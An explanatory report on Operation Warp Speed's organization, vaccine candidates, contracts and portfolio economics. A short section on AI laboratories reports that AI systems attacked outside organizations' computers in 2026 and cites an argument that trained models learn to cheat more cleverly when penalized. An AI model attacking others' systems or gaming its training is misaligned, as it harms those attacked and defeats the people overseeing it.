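# Operation Warp Speed as emergency state direction of private research and development

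## What Operation Warp Speed was

Operation Warp Speed was the United States government's program to speed the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Defense ran it together. Private companies made the vaccines, while the departments chose which companies to back, paid some of them to run trials and build up production, promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the products worked, and helped with supplies and shipping. The stated goal was 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. HHS also used the program to pay for treatments, such as an antibody drug from Regeneron, but the program became known for the vaccines.

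### From January 2020 to December 2021

The genetic sequence of the new coronavirus became public on January 10, 2020, according to *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), a study of the program by the Institute for Progress, a policy group. Within days researchers had used the sequence to design a first candidate, one of the competing products that a program may fund. In *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Jeff Coller cites that speed as a reason to make such a program permanent. The biotechnology company Moderna began testing its candidate in people on March 16, three days after President Trump declared a national emergency.

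The federal government began funding the companies before the program existed. The first award listed in the HHS fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* is $456 million for Johnson & Johnson, whose vaccine arm is Janssen, on March 30. Moderna followed on April 16, with up to $483 million. When Trump presented Operation Warp Speed in the White House Rose Garden on May 15, he was partly giving a name and a command structure to work that had already started.

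Sources differ on when Operation Warp Speed began. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives May 15, 2020, in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) and April in *COVID-19* (2022). The two dates probably refer to different moments, since officials were planning the program in April and the press had heard of it by the end of that month. The program's legal footing came later, when the two department heads signed a memorandum of understanding on June 5, according to Hall and Packard's *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (2022), an account by two Defense Department officials who served in the organization in its last months.

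Moderna and Pfizer both began their large final trials on July 27. On December 11, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical products may go on sale, gave Pfizer's vaccine an emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed medical product in a declared emergency. Health workers gave the first shots in the United States outside a trial on December 14, eleven months after the sequence appeared and seven months after the Rose Garden announcement. The FDA gave Moderna's vaccine the same authorization on December 18.

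According to GAO, the government stopped using the name "Operation Warp Speed" in January 2021, when the Biden administration took office, but the partnership continued. The memorandum would have expired that month, but the departments had extended it, and in April they signed a new one that renamed the partnership the HHS-DOD COVID-19 Countermeasures Acceleration Group. Hall and Packard date the change to May 1, when the new memorandum took effect. The group dissolved on December 31, 2021, and an office inside HHS took over its duties. The Defense Department was due to keep helping with purchases until at least September 2023.

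### Who ran it

Alex Azar, the HHS secretary, co-chaired the program with the defense secretary, who was first Mark Esper and then Christopher Miller. Two men whom Trump introduced at the launch ran it day to day. Moncef Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was the scientific head. His title was chief adviser, and he advised on developing and manufacturing the vaccines. General Gustave Perna, who commanded the Army's supply organization, became chief operating officer, responsible for logistics, supply chains, production and delivery. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and said, "That means big and that means fast" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine*, 2020).

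Warp Speed kept research inside private companies, unlike the Manhattan Project. The government paid these companies through an existing HHS office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA normally funds drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attack, for which the commercial market is small or uncertain. It rates each project's technical readiness on a nine-step scale, from basic research to a licensed product, and uses the rating in funding decisions. BARDA had supported Johnson & Johnson's Ebola vaccine in this way, and the company built its COVID-19 candidate on the same technology. Army purchasing staff worked alongside BARDA and brought the Defense Department's more flexible forms of contract.

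Within HHS, the National Institutes of Health oversaw the design of trials, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worked on distribution. The FDA advised companies and issued guidance, but it made its authorization decisions independently of the program's leaders, who had an interest in seeing the products authorized.

A board oversaw the operating staff and could act without White House clearance. The Institute for Progress attributes the program's speed partly to the fact that the team reported directly to Jared Kushner, the president's senior adviser, who reported to Trump. It says such support usually appears only in emergencies.

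### The six developers and their technologies

The program announced support for six vaccine candidates, all aimed at the spike protein. The coronavirus uses this protein, found on its surface, to enter human cells. A person whose immune system has already been exposed to the spike can recognize the virus and neutralize it. The candidates differed in how they presented the spike to the body, and none required growing the live coronavirus, which saved time and removed a hazard.

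Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Tiny fat particles carry the mRNA into cells, which follow the instructions and make the spike protein, and the immune system reacts to it. The mRNA never enters the cell's nucleus, where the DNA is. Researchers had been working on mRNA medicines since the late 1980s.

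Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, which worked with the University of Oxford, used a viral vector. This is a different, mostly harmless virus, altered so that it cannot reproduce, that carries a gene coding for the spike protein into cells. Johnson & Johnson used a human cold virus and AstraZeneca used one from chimpanzees. The gene enters the cell's nucleus, and the cell then produces the spike protein.

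Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership used the oldest approach. Their vaccines contained factory-made spike protein and an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Vaccines against hepatitis B and tetanus work on the same principle.

GAO describes the protein method as proven. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA, the method behind the first two vaccines to win authorization. GAO says the same of the vector method, but the European Commission had approved Johnson & Johnson's Ebola vaccine, which used it. The program's officials also considered a fourth technology, a weakened virus that can still multiply in the body, but backed no candidate that used it.

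The dates below come from HHS and from GAO's two audits. An award marked with an asterisk came before the program's launch.

| Developer | Technology | First federal award | Start of final-stage U.S. trial | FDA authorization by January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | March 30, 2020* | September 22, 2020 | 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | April 16, 2020* | July 27, 2020 | December 18, 2020 |
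| AstraZeneca, with Oxford | Viral vector | May 21, 2020 | August 31, 2020 | None |
| Novavax | Protein | July 7, 2020 | By January 2021 | None |
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | July 22, 2020 | July 27, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | July 31, 2020 | Not begun by January 2021 | None |

### How a vaccine ordinarily reaches the public

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (November 2020). The previous fastest, the mumps vaccine, took more than four years.

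Vaccine development starts with an exploratory stage, in which researchers pick a target on the virus and design a candidate. In the preclinical stage, they test it on cells and animals to see whether it looks safe and provokes a protective immune response. Trials in people follow, in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and tests safety and side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to a few hundred people and provides the first evidence of effectiveness and common short-term side effects. Phase 3 involves several hundred to thousands of people, including some at higher risk of infection, and provides most of the evidence on whether the vaccine prevents disease. The company then applies for a license. The FDA reviews the trial data and the manufacturing process, because a vaccine is not usable if a factory cannot make it consistently.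 The FDA sometimes requires further study after licensing, called phase 4.

Companies tend to take these steps one at a time, largely because of money. Two of the vaccine companies told GAO that each phase is costly, especially the later ones, and helps them judge whether the next is likely to succeed. A firm that waits for phase 2 results before paying for phase 3 limits its losses. A company makes some vaccine early to supply its trials and to have a process to show the regulator, but it has little reason to build factories for hundreds of millions of doses while the product may still fail. A product could also wait up to six months for the FDA's go-ahead between phases 2 and 3, according to the Institute for Progress.

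Much of the waiting in ordinary development can be removed if someone is willing to absorb the financial losses. HHS planned to run steps at the same time without skipping any, which it said raised the financial risk but not the risk to patients. GAO's audit supports this claim on one important point, because every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large trials.

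Emergency use authorization shortens the final stage of the process. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. A license requires more certainty. The FDA can also revoke an authorization, as it did in 2020 for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which turned out not to work against COVID-19.

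### Buying, paying for work, and ordering

The government used three degrees of direction in Operation Warp Speed rather than directing the vaccine effort as a whole. The three degrees differ in who decides what work to do and who loses money if the work fails.

The lightest form of state direction was buying. On July 22, 2020, HHS agreed in an advance purchase contract to pay Pfizer up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine. Pfizer kept control of its research and paid for it. Its phase 3 trial began five days after the announcement, too soon for the contract to have prompted the trial. But the contract may well have affected how much vaccine Pfizer was ready to make before the results came in.

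The government went further when it paid for specific work. Moderna got money for early development, then $472 million more in July for late-stage trials and up to $1.5 billion in August for manufacturing. By December the total, including a second order of 100 million doses, had reached $4.1 billion. The government would have borne much of the loss if the vaccine had failed, and in return it had a say in the work. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference in treatment to company size, since Moderna could not take the risks that its larger competitors could. It is therefore more plausible that federal money changed what Moderna did than what Pfizer did, though this is not proof.

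Some agreements combined payment for work with a purchase of doses. HHS paid Novavax $1.6 billion to demonstrate large-scale manufacturing, and the agreement gave HHS ownership of the 100 million doses it expected the work to produce.

The government also gave orders that companies could not decline. By December 2020, federal agencies had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own needs first in private production. A supplier must fill a rated order before unrated ones. The program used the act for things like tubing, syringes and bioreactors (the tanks in which manufacturers grow cells). These orders determined who got scarce equipment first but did not tell any scientist what to study.

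### AI laboratories and safety work

An AI laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. Safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm. Interpretability research, for example, tries to understand what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The work is unfinished. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

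In 2026 AI systems from several laboratories attacked the computers of outside organizations, and in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for a slower pace, as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* recounts. The White House responded with a voluntary pact. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Operation Warp Speed's methods fall between a voluntary pact and a statute, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) had proposed borrowing them more than a year before these events. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to be ready to give laboratories incentives to move resources from their riskiest research into making further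 automation safer, though they are unsure that the benefits would outweigh the costs. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, which warned in 2023 that the Warp Speed model suits only problems where the government can specify exactly what it wants and companies can deliver it without a major scientific breakthrough.

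## Testing whether the emergency fits and choosing the candidates

Operation Warp Speed's success led politicians and advocates to call for the same approach to other problems, from Alzheimer's disease to climate change. Running every step of development at once costs much more than running them in order, and it takes officials and companies away from other work. A government therefore needs a way to tell beforehand whether a problem justifies the expense, and then to decide which companies to back.

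### Five conditions for a crash program

*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest test of whether a problem merits a program like Warp Speed, which it calls an innovation mission. It proposes five conditions. The problem must matter to the whole nation and be urgent, and solving it must take unusual coordination among agencies and companies. Officials must be able to define a technological goal, and the commercial market must be unable to reach that goal by itself. An earlier draft by D'Souza and Snyder had only three conditions: scale, speed and spillovers, which are benefits that reach people other than the buyer, as when a vaccinated person does not infect a neighbor.

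COVID-19 easily met the condition of national importance. Two economists forecast in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in deaths, illness and lost output. That comes to about $26 billion a day, so ending the pandemic one day sooner would have repaid Warp Speed's budget, which most accounts put at $18 billion. D'Souza and colleagues add that the government must also be willing to treat the problem as a top priority, because otherwise the program's leaders will not get authority over other agencies.

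An urgent problem, by their definition, causes losses that mount week by week, and often has a deadline after which a solution loses most of its value. Urgency justifies paying for several approaches at once. Four vaccines that each take a year to develop would take four years if a government tried them one after another, but only one year if it funded them all together. Without urgency, trying them in sequence is better, because an early success saves the cost of the remaining attempts and the next team can learn from an early failure. Agencies and companies also tolerate exceptions to their usual procedures when a problem is urgent, though not for long. After Slaoui left in February 2021, the program soon went back to ordinary administration.

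The condition about the market can apply even to a product that every government wants to buy, because the price can be far below the product's value. The highest price the United States paid was $40 for a full course of vaccination, while one estimate put the worldwide value of each course of early manufacturing capacity at $5,800. A fixed price also gives a company little reason to hurry. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a firm with a contract to supply a billion people at $40 each. The firm earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes twelve times the capacity. The market would probably have produced a COVID-19 vaccine eventually, and the public money was mostly for speed and quantity.

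Many problems that meet the other conditions lack a defined goal. Officials should be able to write down in advance what the product must do and how they will measure it, which they cannot do while the basic science is unsettled. D'Souza and colleagues measure readiness on the nine-step scale that the Defense Department and NASA use. They look for technologies in the middle, because those near the bottom still need discoveries that cannot be scheduled and those near the top can be finished without a special program. Just before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were at about step 6 or 7.

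Wartime vaccine programs illustrate the importance of scientific readiness. During the Second World War, an American commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in under two years, building on research that began in the 1930s. Crash programs of the 1940s against anthrax and some other germs failed because researchers understood those germs less well. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, likewise advise policymakers to examine the state of the fundamental science before designing a program.

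D'Souza and colleagues think the Biden administration's Cancer Moonshot, with $1.8 billion over seven years, was right to be modest, because cancer research may need discoveries that build on one another. They find carbon removal a much better fit. Whoever pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air gets almost none of the benefit, and a program could set a countable target, such as a billion tons a year by 2030 at under $100 a ton. But climate damage builds up over decades, so carbon removal meets their urgency condition only under a looser definition of urgency than theirs.

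The test rests on reasoning from cases. In slides for a talk on the paper, D'Souza and colleagues say there will be no regressions or theorems. To find earlier missions, they asked the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a list of government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, then discarded the ones that plainly did not belong. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective. They also did not score the missions, which range from the Manhattan Project to the Strategic Defense Initiative against missiles, on the five conditions. So the test sensibly explains why Warp Speed suited its problem, but there is little evidence that it can predict which future programs will work.

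### Why Azar would not do it for Alzheimer's disease

Alex Azar, the health secretary who set up the program, has a simpler test. In an interview for Statecraft, *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, he said that "it was about execution. It wasn't about discovery." In 2020 there were more than a hundred possible vaccines. People were also recovering from COVID-19, which showed that the body could make antibodies good enough to defeat the virus, so a vaccine only had to provoke the same response without the disease. The remaining work was trials, manufacturing and shipping, all of which money and organization can speed up. GAO's auditors provide some independent support. They found that development generally followed traditional practices, and companies told them that the main difference was the compressed schedule.

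Alzheimer's researchers, by contrast, still disagree about the cause of the disease. Some blame amyloid, a protein that builds up between brain cells, and others blame tangles of another protein, tau, inside the cells. If a government paid for huge trials and factories now, it might test and manufacture the wrong treatment. Azar said he would support a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's once scientists had established the cause and how a treatment would act on it.

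D'Souza and colleagues also think the science is not ready, but they add that Alzheimer's is not infectious, so it does not suddenly put most of the population at risk, and that a drug that prevented or cured it would earn its maker a fortune without any government contract. If researchers settled the cause, Azar's stated objection would disappear, but the market objection would grow stronger, because a company with a proven target could raise the money itself. Azar may be closer to their view than this suggests. When the interviewer asked about Project NextGen, a later federal effort on COVID-19 vaccines, he said that the first thing to establish was whether companies would do the work without the government.

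Policymakers who reject a full mission can still use parts of it. Congress already gave Alzheimer's research $3.8 billion in 2023 through the normal budget. D'Souza and colleagues suggest spending some of the public money on approaches that few companies are pursuing, and speeding up trials and regulatory review.

### What already existed in May 2020

Warp Speed could concentrate on execution because others had made the discoveries. Scientists had studied two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, and *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports that this work led most developers to target the spike protein or part of it. Publicly funded researchers had also spent the previous decade learning how to stabilize such proteins and deliver mRNA into cells. As a result, scientists at Moderna and the National Institutes of Health went from a final design to the first volunteer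 in only 63 days, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. They reached that point two months before the Rose Garden announcement.

The mRNA method was especially quick to adapt. In Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020), Slaoui compared such a technology to a tape recorder in which only the tape changes. He estimated that 99% of an mRNA vaccine is identical whichever virus it is for, so the developers could reuse more than ten years of research. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had earlier set out to prove that developers could make vaccines of this general kind quickly in an outbreak.

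BARDA already had staff, industry contacts and projects under way, but its way of paying companies helped prompt the new program. Azar recalls that he and Robert Kadlec, the HHS official in charge of preparedness, began working toward Warp Speed after BARDA granted half a billion dollars to a pharmaceutical company. A grant of that kind set no terms for the product's price, quantity or delivery date. For trials, the government could call on the National Institutes of Health, which was working with Moderna from the start, and on Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which later helped recruit and organize phase 3 volunteers.

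Money would be the hardest of these advantages to repeat. When Azar worked at HHS under President George W. Bush, he helped ask Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu but could not get it through, even with the leaders of Congress involved. In 2020 the government had already committed about $2 trillion to pandemic relief, and he told his planners to take money "off the table" as a concern. He doubts that Congress would have approved the program as a separate request. He thinks the White House budget office would have blocked a $26 billion request for fear that legislators would add enough other spending to bring the total to half a trillion dollars.

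Whether an emergency suits this approach therefore depends on more than the problem itself. An equally deadly epidemic could meet all five of D'Souza and colleagues' conditions, including importance and urgency, but if the virus were of an unfamiliar kind and the country had not already voted relief money, the government could still be unable to act this quickly. Azar worries that people now expect a vaccine against any new disease within seven months. He recalls Slaoui saying in his job interview that everything had to go right without a day's delay.

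### A goal that officials could count

D'Souza and colleagues contrast DARPA's usual aim of proving that something can be done with Warp Speed's goal of delivering 300 million usable doses, the first by January 2021. Warp Speed's leaders could use any technology that worked.

Setting a target number of doses let officials screen out companies that would never make enough. Officials could also agree with the FDA and the developers on what a successful vaccine had to achieve, so that every trial measured similar results. They could then promise to pay for a specified quantity, which is hard to do without a clear definition of success. The target also let outsiders see when the program fell behind.

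The program's dose target was clearer than its timetable. At the Rose Garden launch, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury later judged too optimistic by a factor of about ten. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* quotes a later statement of the objectives that promised tens of millions of doses from the end of 2020 and as many as 300 million by mid-2021. The meaning of the number also shifted. Azar describes the goal as enough vaccine for all Americans, but if each person needs two doses, 300 million doses cover only 150 million people.

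Officials knew that the virus might mutate, but the program kept to its precise goal and did not fund vaccines designed to resist new variants, for example by teaching the immune system to recognize a second part of the virus. D'Souza and colleagues defend the choice because a more ambitious vaccine might have arrived later or failed, and even an imperfect one was very valuable in the first winter. They also say the question needs more analysis. Waves of new variants did follow, so the narrow goal had a drawback even if it was the right choice.

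### Several technologies, two developers for each

At the outset, Slaoui planned to back two developers in each of four technologies (mRNA, viral vectors, proteins with an adjuvant, and a weakened virus) to guard against failure, delay and poor execution. If a scientific failure defeated every vaccine of one kind, another technology could still work, and if a company with a sound idea ran into trouble with its trials or factories, the second developer could still produce a vaccine of the same kind.

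General Perna described some of the selection criteria in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021). A candidate had to use one of the four technologies that officials had judged most likely to produce a safe and effective vaccine. Its developer also had to show that its manufacturing process was productive and consistent enough to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. This excluded laboratories with no realistic way to manufacture a good vaccine, but small companies could still qualify, as Moderna did before the government paid for much of its expansion.

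The list of four technologies excluded inactivated vaccines, which contain virus that the manufacturer has grown and then killed. The method is old and proven, and several developers abroad were already testing it against COVID-19 in large trials. But it requires growing the live coronavirus in large quantities, a hazard that Warp Speed's candidates avoided.

The plan called for eight candidates, and Guts and Growth's blog post *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn on the advantage of moving eight forward together. The program announced only six because it backed no developer in the weakened-virus group. Backing two developers in each of the other groups proved useful almost immediately, because one fell behind the other in both the vector group and the protein group.

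Choosing among companies invites political pressure. Slaoui asked the officials recruiting him whether anyone would interfere with the program and, according to a profile published by 1619 Education, took the job once he was satisfied with their answer.

### Why the four likeliest candidates are not the best four

Funding the candidates with the highest chances of success can be a mistake, because candidates that share a technology can fail together. Athey and colleagues use a model in which failure can happen at several levels. They assume a 10% chance that no vaccine works against the disease. Each technology then has a 20% chance of failing, or 40% for mRNA because nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine. Each variety within a technology has a further 20% chance of failing. Finally, a candidate can fail for reasons of its own, and for one already in phase 3 that chance is 50%.

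A candidate has to get past every level, so an inactivated vaccine in phase 3 has a chance of success of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28.8%. An mRNA vaccine at the same stage has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 21.6%.

Suppose an official in August 2020 could fund only four candidates and chose the four with the best individual chances of success, 28.8% each. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that all four failed would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7%, leaving a 74.3% chance of at least one success. But three of the four were inactivated vaccines, and the fourth used a viral vector. If the inactivated method did not work against this virus, those three would fail together.

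The calculation groups the three inactivated vaccines because they depend on the same technology and the same variety of it. There is a 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, chance that both work. If they do, each candidate has a 0.5 chance of succeeding in its own trial, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.875. The group's chance of success is therefore 0.64 × 0.875, or 0.56. The vector vaccine's chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32. The chance that the group and the vector vaccine both fail is 0.44 × 0.68, or about 0.30, so at least one vaccine succeeds about 70% of the time. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that a vaccine against the disease is possible at all gives an overall chance of success of 63.1%.

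Replacing one of the inactivated vaccines with the mRNA candidate raises the chance of at least one success to 65.8%, even though the mRNA candidate is less likely to work than the vaccine it replaces. The chance that at least one of the two remaining inactivated vaccines succeeds is 0.48, and the mRNA candidate's chance is 0.24. The chance that all three groups fail is 0.52 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 0.27.

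| The four candidates | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Four at 28.8%, if their failures were independent | 74.3% |
| Three inactivated and one viral vector, with shared risks | 63.1% |
| Two inactivated, one viral vector and one mRNA at 21.6%, with shared risks | 65.8% |

The third inactivated vaccine adds about 5 percentage points to the first three candidates' chances, and the mRNA vaccine adds nearly 8. On these inputs, replacing the third inactivated vaccine with the mRNA vaccine is worthwhile as long as the mRNA candidate's own chance is above roughly 14%. That margin matters because the inputs are the modelers' judgments, based on published research and conversations with experts. According to D'Souza and colleagues, some experts thought the chance of a working mRNA vaccine was close to zero. An official who believed those experts would have been right to keep the third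 inactivated vaccine.

A government cannot count on companies to spread themselves across technologies in this way. D'Souza and colleagues borrow an economic model in which researchers crowd into the most promising area because they consider only their own prospects, not how much they duplicate one another's work. Unpopular technologies then get too little attention. A public funder therefore has reason to reconsider difficult approaches, though some are still too unpromising to fund.

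### Six candidates or twenty

On May 4, 2020, eleven days before Trump presented the program, four economists proposed in the New York Times that the United States spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. Warp Speed backed six, at a cost usually put at $18 billion. In February 2021 one of the four, Alex Tabarrok, was still complaining in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* that governments had spent trillions on relief and perhaps only $20 billion on vaccines. The other three co-wrote the 2022 paper by Athey and colleagues, and one of them, Christopher Snyder, also co-wrote the test of five conditions. Most of the analysis in favor of a larger program therefore comes from one group, although its members have been candid about the weak points.

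In one model, the best set of six candidates has a 74.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 85.8% for fifteen candidates and 87.3% for twenty. The gains shrink because each added candidate is weaker than the last, and because a 10% risk that no vaccine works keeps any portfolio below 90%. Warp Speed's actual six had about a 74% chance on the same inputs. That figure generously treats all six as already in phase 3, and it assumes that each pair shared a variety as well as a technology. By modelers' 2020 estimates, the program therefore had about a one-in-four chance of producing no successful vaccine.

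Whether reducing that risk was worth the money depends on what failure would have cost. Athey and colleagues calculate that going from five candidates to fifteen raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points and the cost by $123.8 billion, partly because every winner receives a price high enough to attract a candidate that is unlikely to succeed. The expansion pays for itself if success is worth at least $825 billion. They compare this with a gain of $1.6 trillion, but that figure comes from estimates of worldwide benefit, while the program they are costing would supply only the United States. D'Souza and colleagues put the American gain from getting vaccines three months sooner at $390 billion with the capacity that Warp Speed installed and $560 billion with the recommended capacity, both below the $825 billion threshold.

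These calculations assume that the country would eventually get a vaccine and that a larger program would only bring it forward. If the failure of all six candidates had meant another year without a vaccine, the loss would have run into trillions of dollars and extra candidates would have been cheap insurance. Nobody could rule out that possibility in May 2020, which is the best argument for the economists' advice.

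In a more refined calculation, the same group gives weaker candidates smaller factories instead of ones that could supply the whole country. It recommends 27 candidates for the United States, at a cost of $55.5 billion and with expected benefits of $301.7 billion. Halving that budget would keep 91% of the net benefit, so the exact number of candidates matters less than it seems. Athey and colleagues say that even the half budget is more than double what Warp Speed spent, but at about $28 billion it is only about 1.5 times the $18 billion they quote. Kadlec and another official, Paul Mango, put the program's spending at between $26 billion and $30 billion. If they are right, Warp Speed may have spent about as much as the half budget, though some of its money went to doses and treatments that the model does not count.

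The program's results suggest that the economists were too pessimistic about individual candidates. Their model gave no candidate better than a 28.8% chance, yet four of the six eventually won authorization in the United States and a fifth won the equivalent in the European Union. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the candidates' outcomes were correlated. But even assuming that the disease yielded to vaccines and that every technology and variety worked, the model gives each phase 3 candidate only an even chance, so at least five of the six would succeed about one time in nine. Either the estimates were too low or the officials chose well, perhaps because they had information from the companies that outsiders lacked. Azar says that his team ran simulations of each candidate's chances, but he admits that he never thought about what would happen if all six failed.

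Athey and colleagues point out that if officials did know which candidates were likely to succeed, they had less reason to fund twenty but more reason to build larger factories for the ones they picked. The economists recommended about twice the capacity that Warp Speed installed, and estimated that the difference would have been worth about $170 billion to the United States. The program went on to miss its early dose targets.

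## Writing contracts that pay for development and promise a purchase

After choosing six developers, officials had to decide when to pay each one and what the government could demand in return. Economists distinguish push funding, which pays a developer's costs whether or not the product works, from pull funding, which pays only for success, for example through a price for each dose that the FDA authorizes. Operation Warp Speed's main form of pull funding was the advance purchase contract, in which the government promised before a product was approved to buy a stated quantity at a stated price if it succeeded.

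Push funding moves the risk of failure from the company to the taxpayer. According to D'Souza and colleagues, all six developers got a promise of purchase, and five also took push funding. Pfizer turned down the push funding.

### The six agreements

The sums below are what the government had committed by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), an audit of pandemic spending. The dose counts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. The government awarded some of the money after the date shown.

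| Developer | First award | Committed | Doses ordered | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | March 30, 2020 | $2.1 billion | 100 million | $1.1 billion for development and trials, $1.0 billion for making doses |
| Moderna | April 16, 2020 | $5.3 billion | 300 million | Development and trials, then doses at a fixed price |
| AstraZeneca | May 21, 2020 | $1.3 billion | 300 million | Development, then making doses |
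| Novavax | July 7, 2020 | $1.6 billion | 100 million | Development and large-scale manufacturing, with the doses going to the government |
| Pfizer | July 21, 2020 | $6.0 billion | 300 million | Authorized doses only |
| Sanofi, with GSK | July 31, 2020 | $1.8 billion | 100 million | Development and manufacturing |

Federal sources disagree about which companies received push funding, which pays for development. The Congressional Research Service lists AstraZeneca and Novavax as only selling doses, and Johnson & Johnson as also receiving development funding. But GAO reports that HHS committed $126 million to AstraZeneca for development. Army officials also told GAO that they had not settled some of the work, including clinical trials, when they made awards to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. The agreements therefore seem to have covered trials as well as doses, which supports D'Souza and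 colleagues' account.

BARDA also funded a seventh candidate outside the program, from Merck and the research organization IAVI. The developers dropped it in January 2021 because it did not protect well enough, so push funding can pay for a product that nobody can use.

### Pfizer, which waited for its money

Pfizer agreed to deliver 100 million doses at $19.50 each if the FDA allowed their use, according to WNYC's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*. The government got an option on up to 500 million more. If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer and BioNTech would have paid for the research, the trials and any doses already made.

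The government controlled the quantity and, for the first 100 million doses, the price. It owned the doses after delivery and gave them to the public free of charge. Pfizer kept control of its research. Because the government was not reimbursing development costs, officials had no bills to audit and no stages of work to approve. The contract also did not give the government the patent rights that usually come with federal research money. D'Souza and colleagues presume in an earlier draft that Pfizer refused push funding to keep the government from claiming any of its intellectual property. That would fit the contract's terms, though a company of Pfizer's size also had less need of the money.

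Delivery dates gave the government less control than they seemed to. On November 10, Azar said on television that Pfizer would supply about 20 million doses a month from the end of that month. But NPR (2021), the public radio network, compared Pfizer's contract with federal allocation data and found that the company did not finish delivering the doses projected for November 27 until mid-January. Part of the delay did no harm, because nobody could use the vaccine before the FDA authorized it on December 11. But for about a month after that, the country had less vaccine than officials planned for.

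The government also had to negotiate with Pfizer for more doses. The talks began in December, after trials had shown the vaccine to be 95% effective, and the government agreed to buy 200 million more doses for $4 billion. That is about $20 a dose, so Pfizer gained little on price from its stronger position.

### Moderna, which took both kinds of money

In August 2020, Moderna signed a contract to supply the federal government with doses. It had already received federal money for early development and late-stage trials, which gave the government a say in how the company ran them.

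The version of the dose contract that Moderna filed with the SEC, the stock-market regulator, called for 100 million doses of 100 micrograms each, in ten-dose vials. It set a fixed price of $12.25 per dose for the first 15 million. Moderna also had to follow an agreed statement of work and deliver a specified set of data and reports.

The government's contract with Moderna began with a nine-month period for the first 100 million doses and included four options to buy another 100 million each, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Moderna Contract W911QY20C0100 P00004* (2021). The periods overlapped, so the whole contract could run for 20 months. When the government exercised an option in June 2021, the price was $16.50 a dose, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Moderna Contract W911QY20C0100 P00007* (2021). That was about a third more than for the first doses, but the option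 had already set the price, so officials did not have to negotiate it then.

Moderna also signed an ordinary federal procurement contract, which includes many standard rules by reference. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, estimated in WNYC's *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms* that those rules would fill dozens or hundreds of pages if written out. The government still could not claim ownership of Moderna's vaccine patents, and it had no agreed price for doses beyond the options.

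### What each kind of funding costs

The draft by D'Souza and colleagues uses an example to show why a government might pay for development even when it could offer a large reward for success. Suppose five candidates have 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chances of success. Each costs $1 billion to develop and prepare for large-scale production, and making the doses costs nothing extra. A company takes part if it expects to recover its costs.

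Under pure pull funding, the company with a 50% chance needs $2 billion if it succeeds, because half the time it will get nothing. The company with a 10% chance needs $10 billion. If the government pays every successful company the same amount, it must offer $10 billion or lose the weakest candidate. The five chances add up to 1.5, so on average 1.5 candidates succeed, and the expected cost is 1.5 × $10 billion, or $15 billion.

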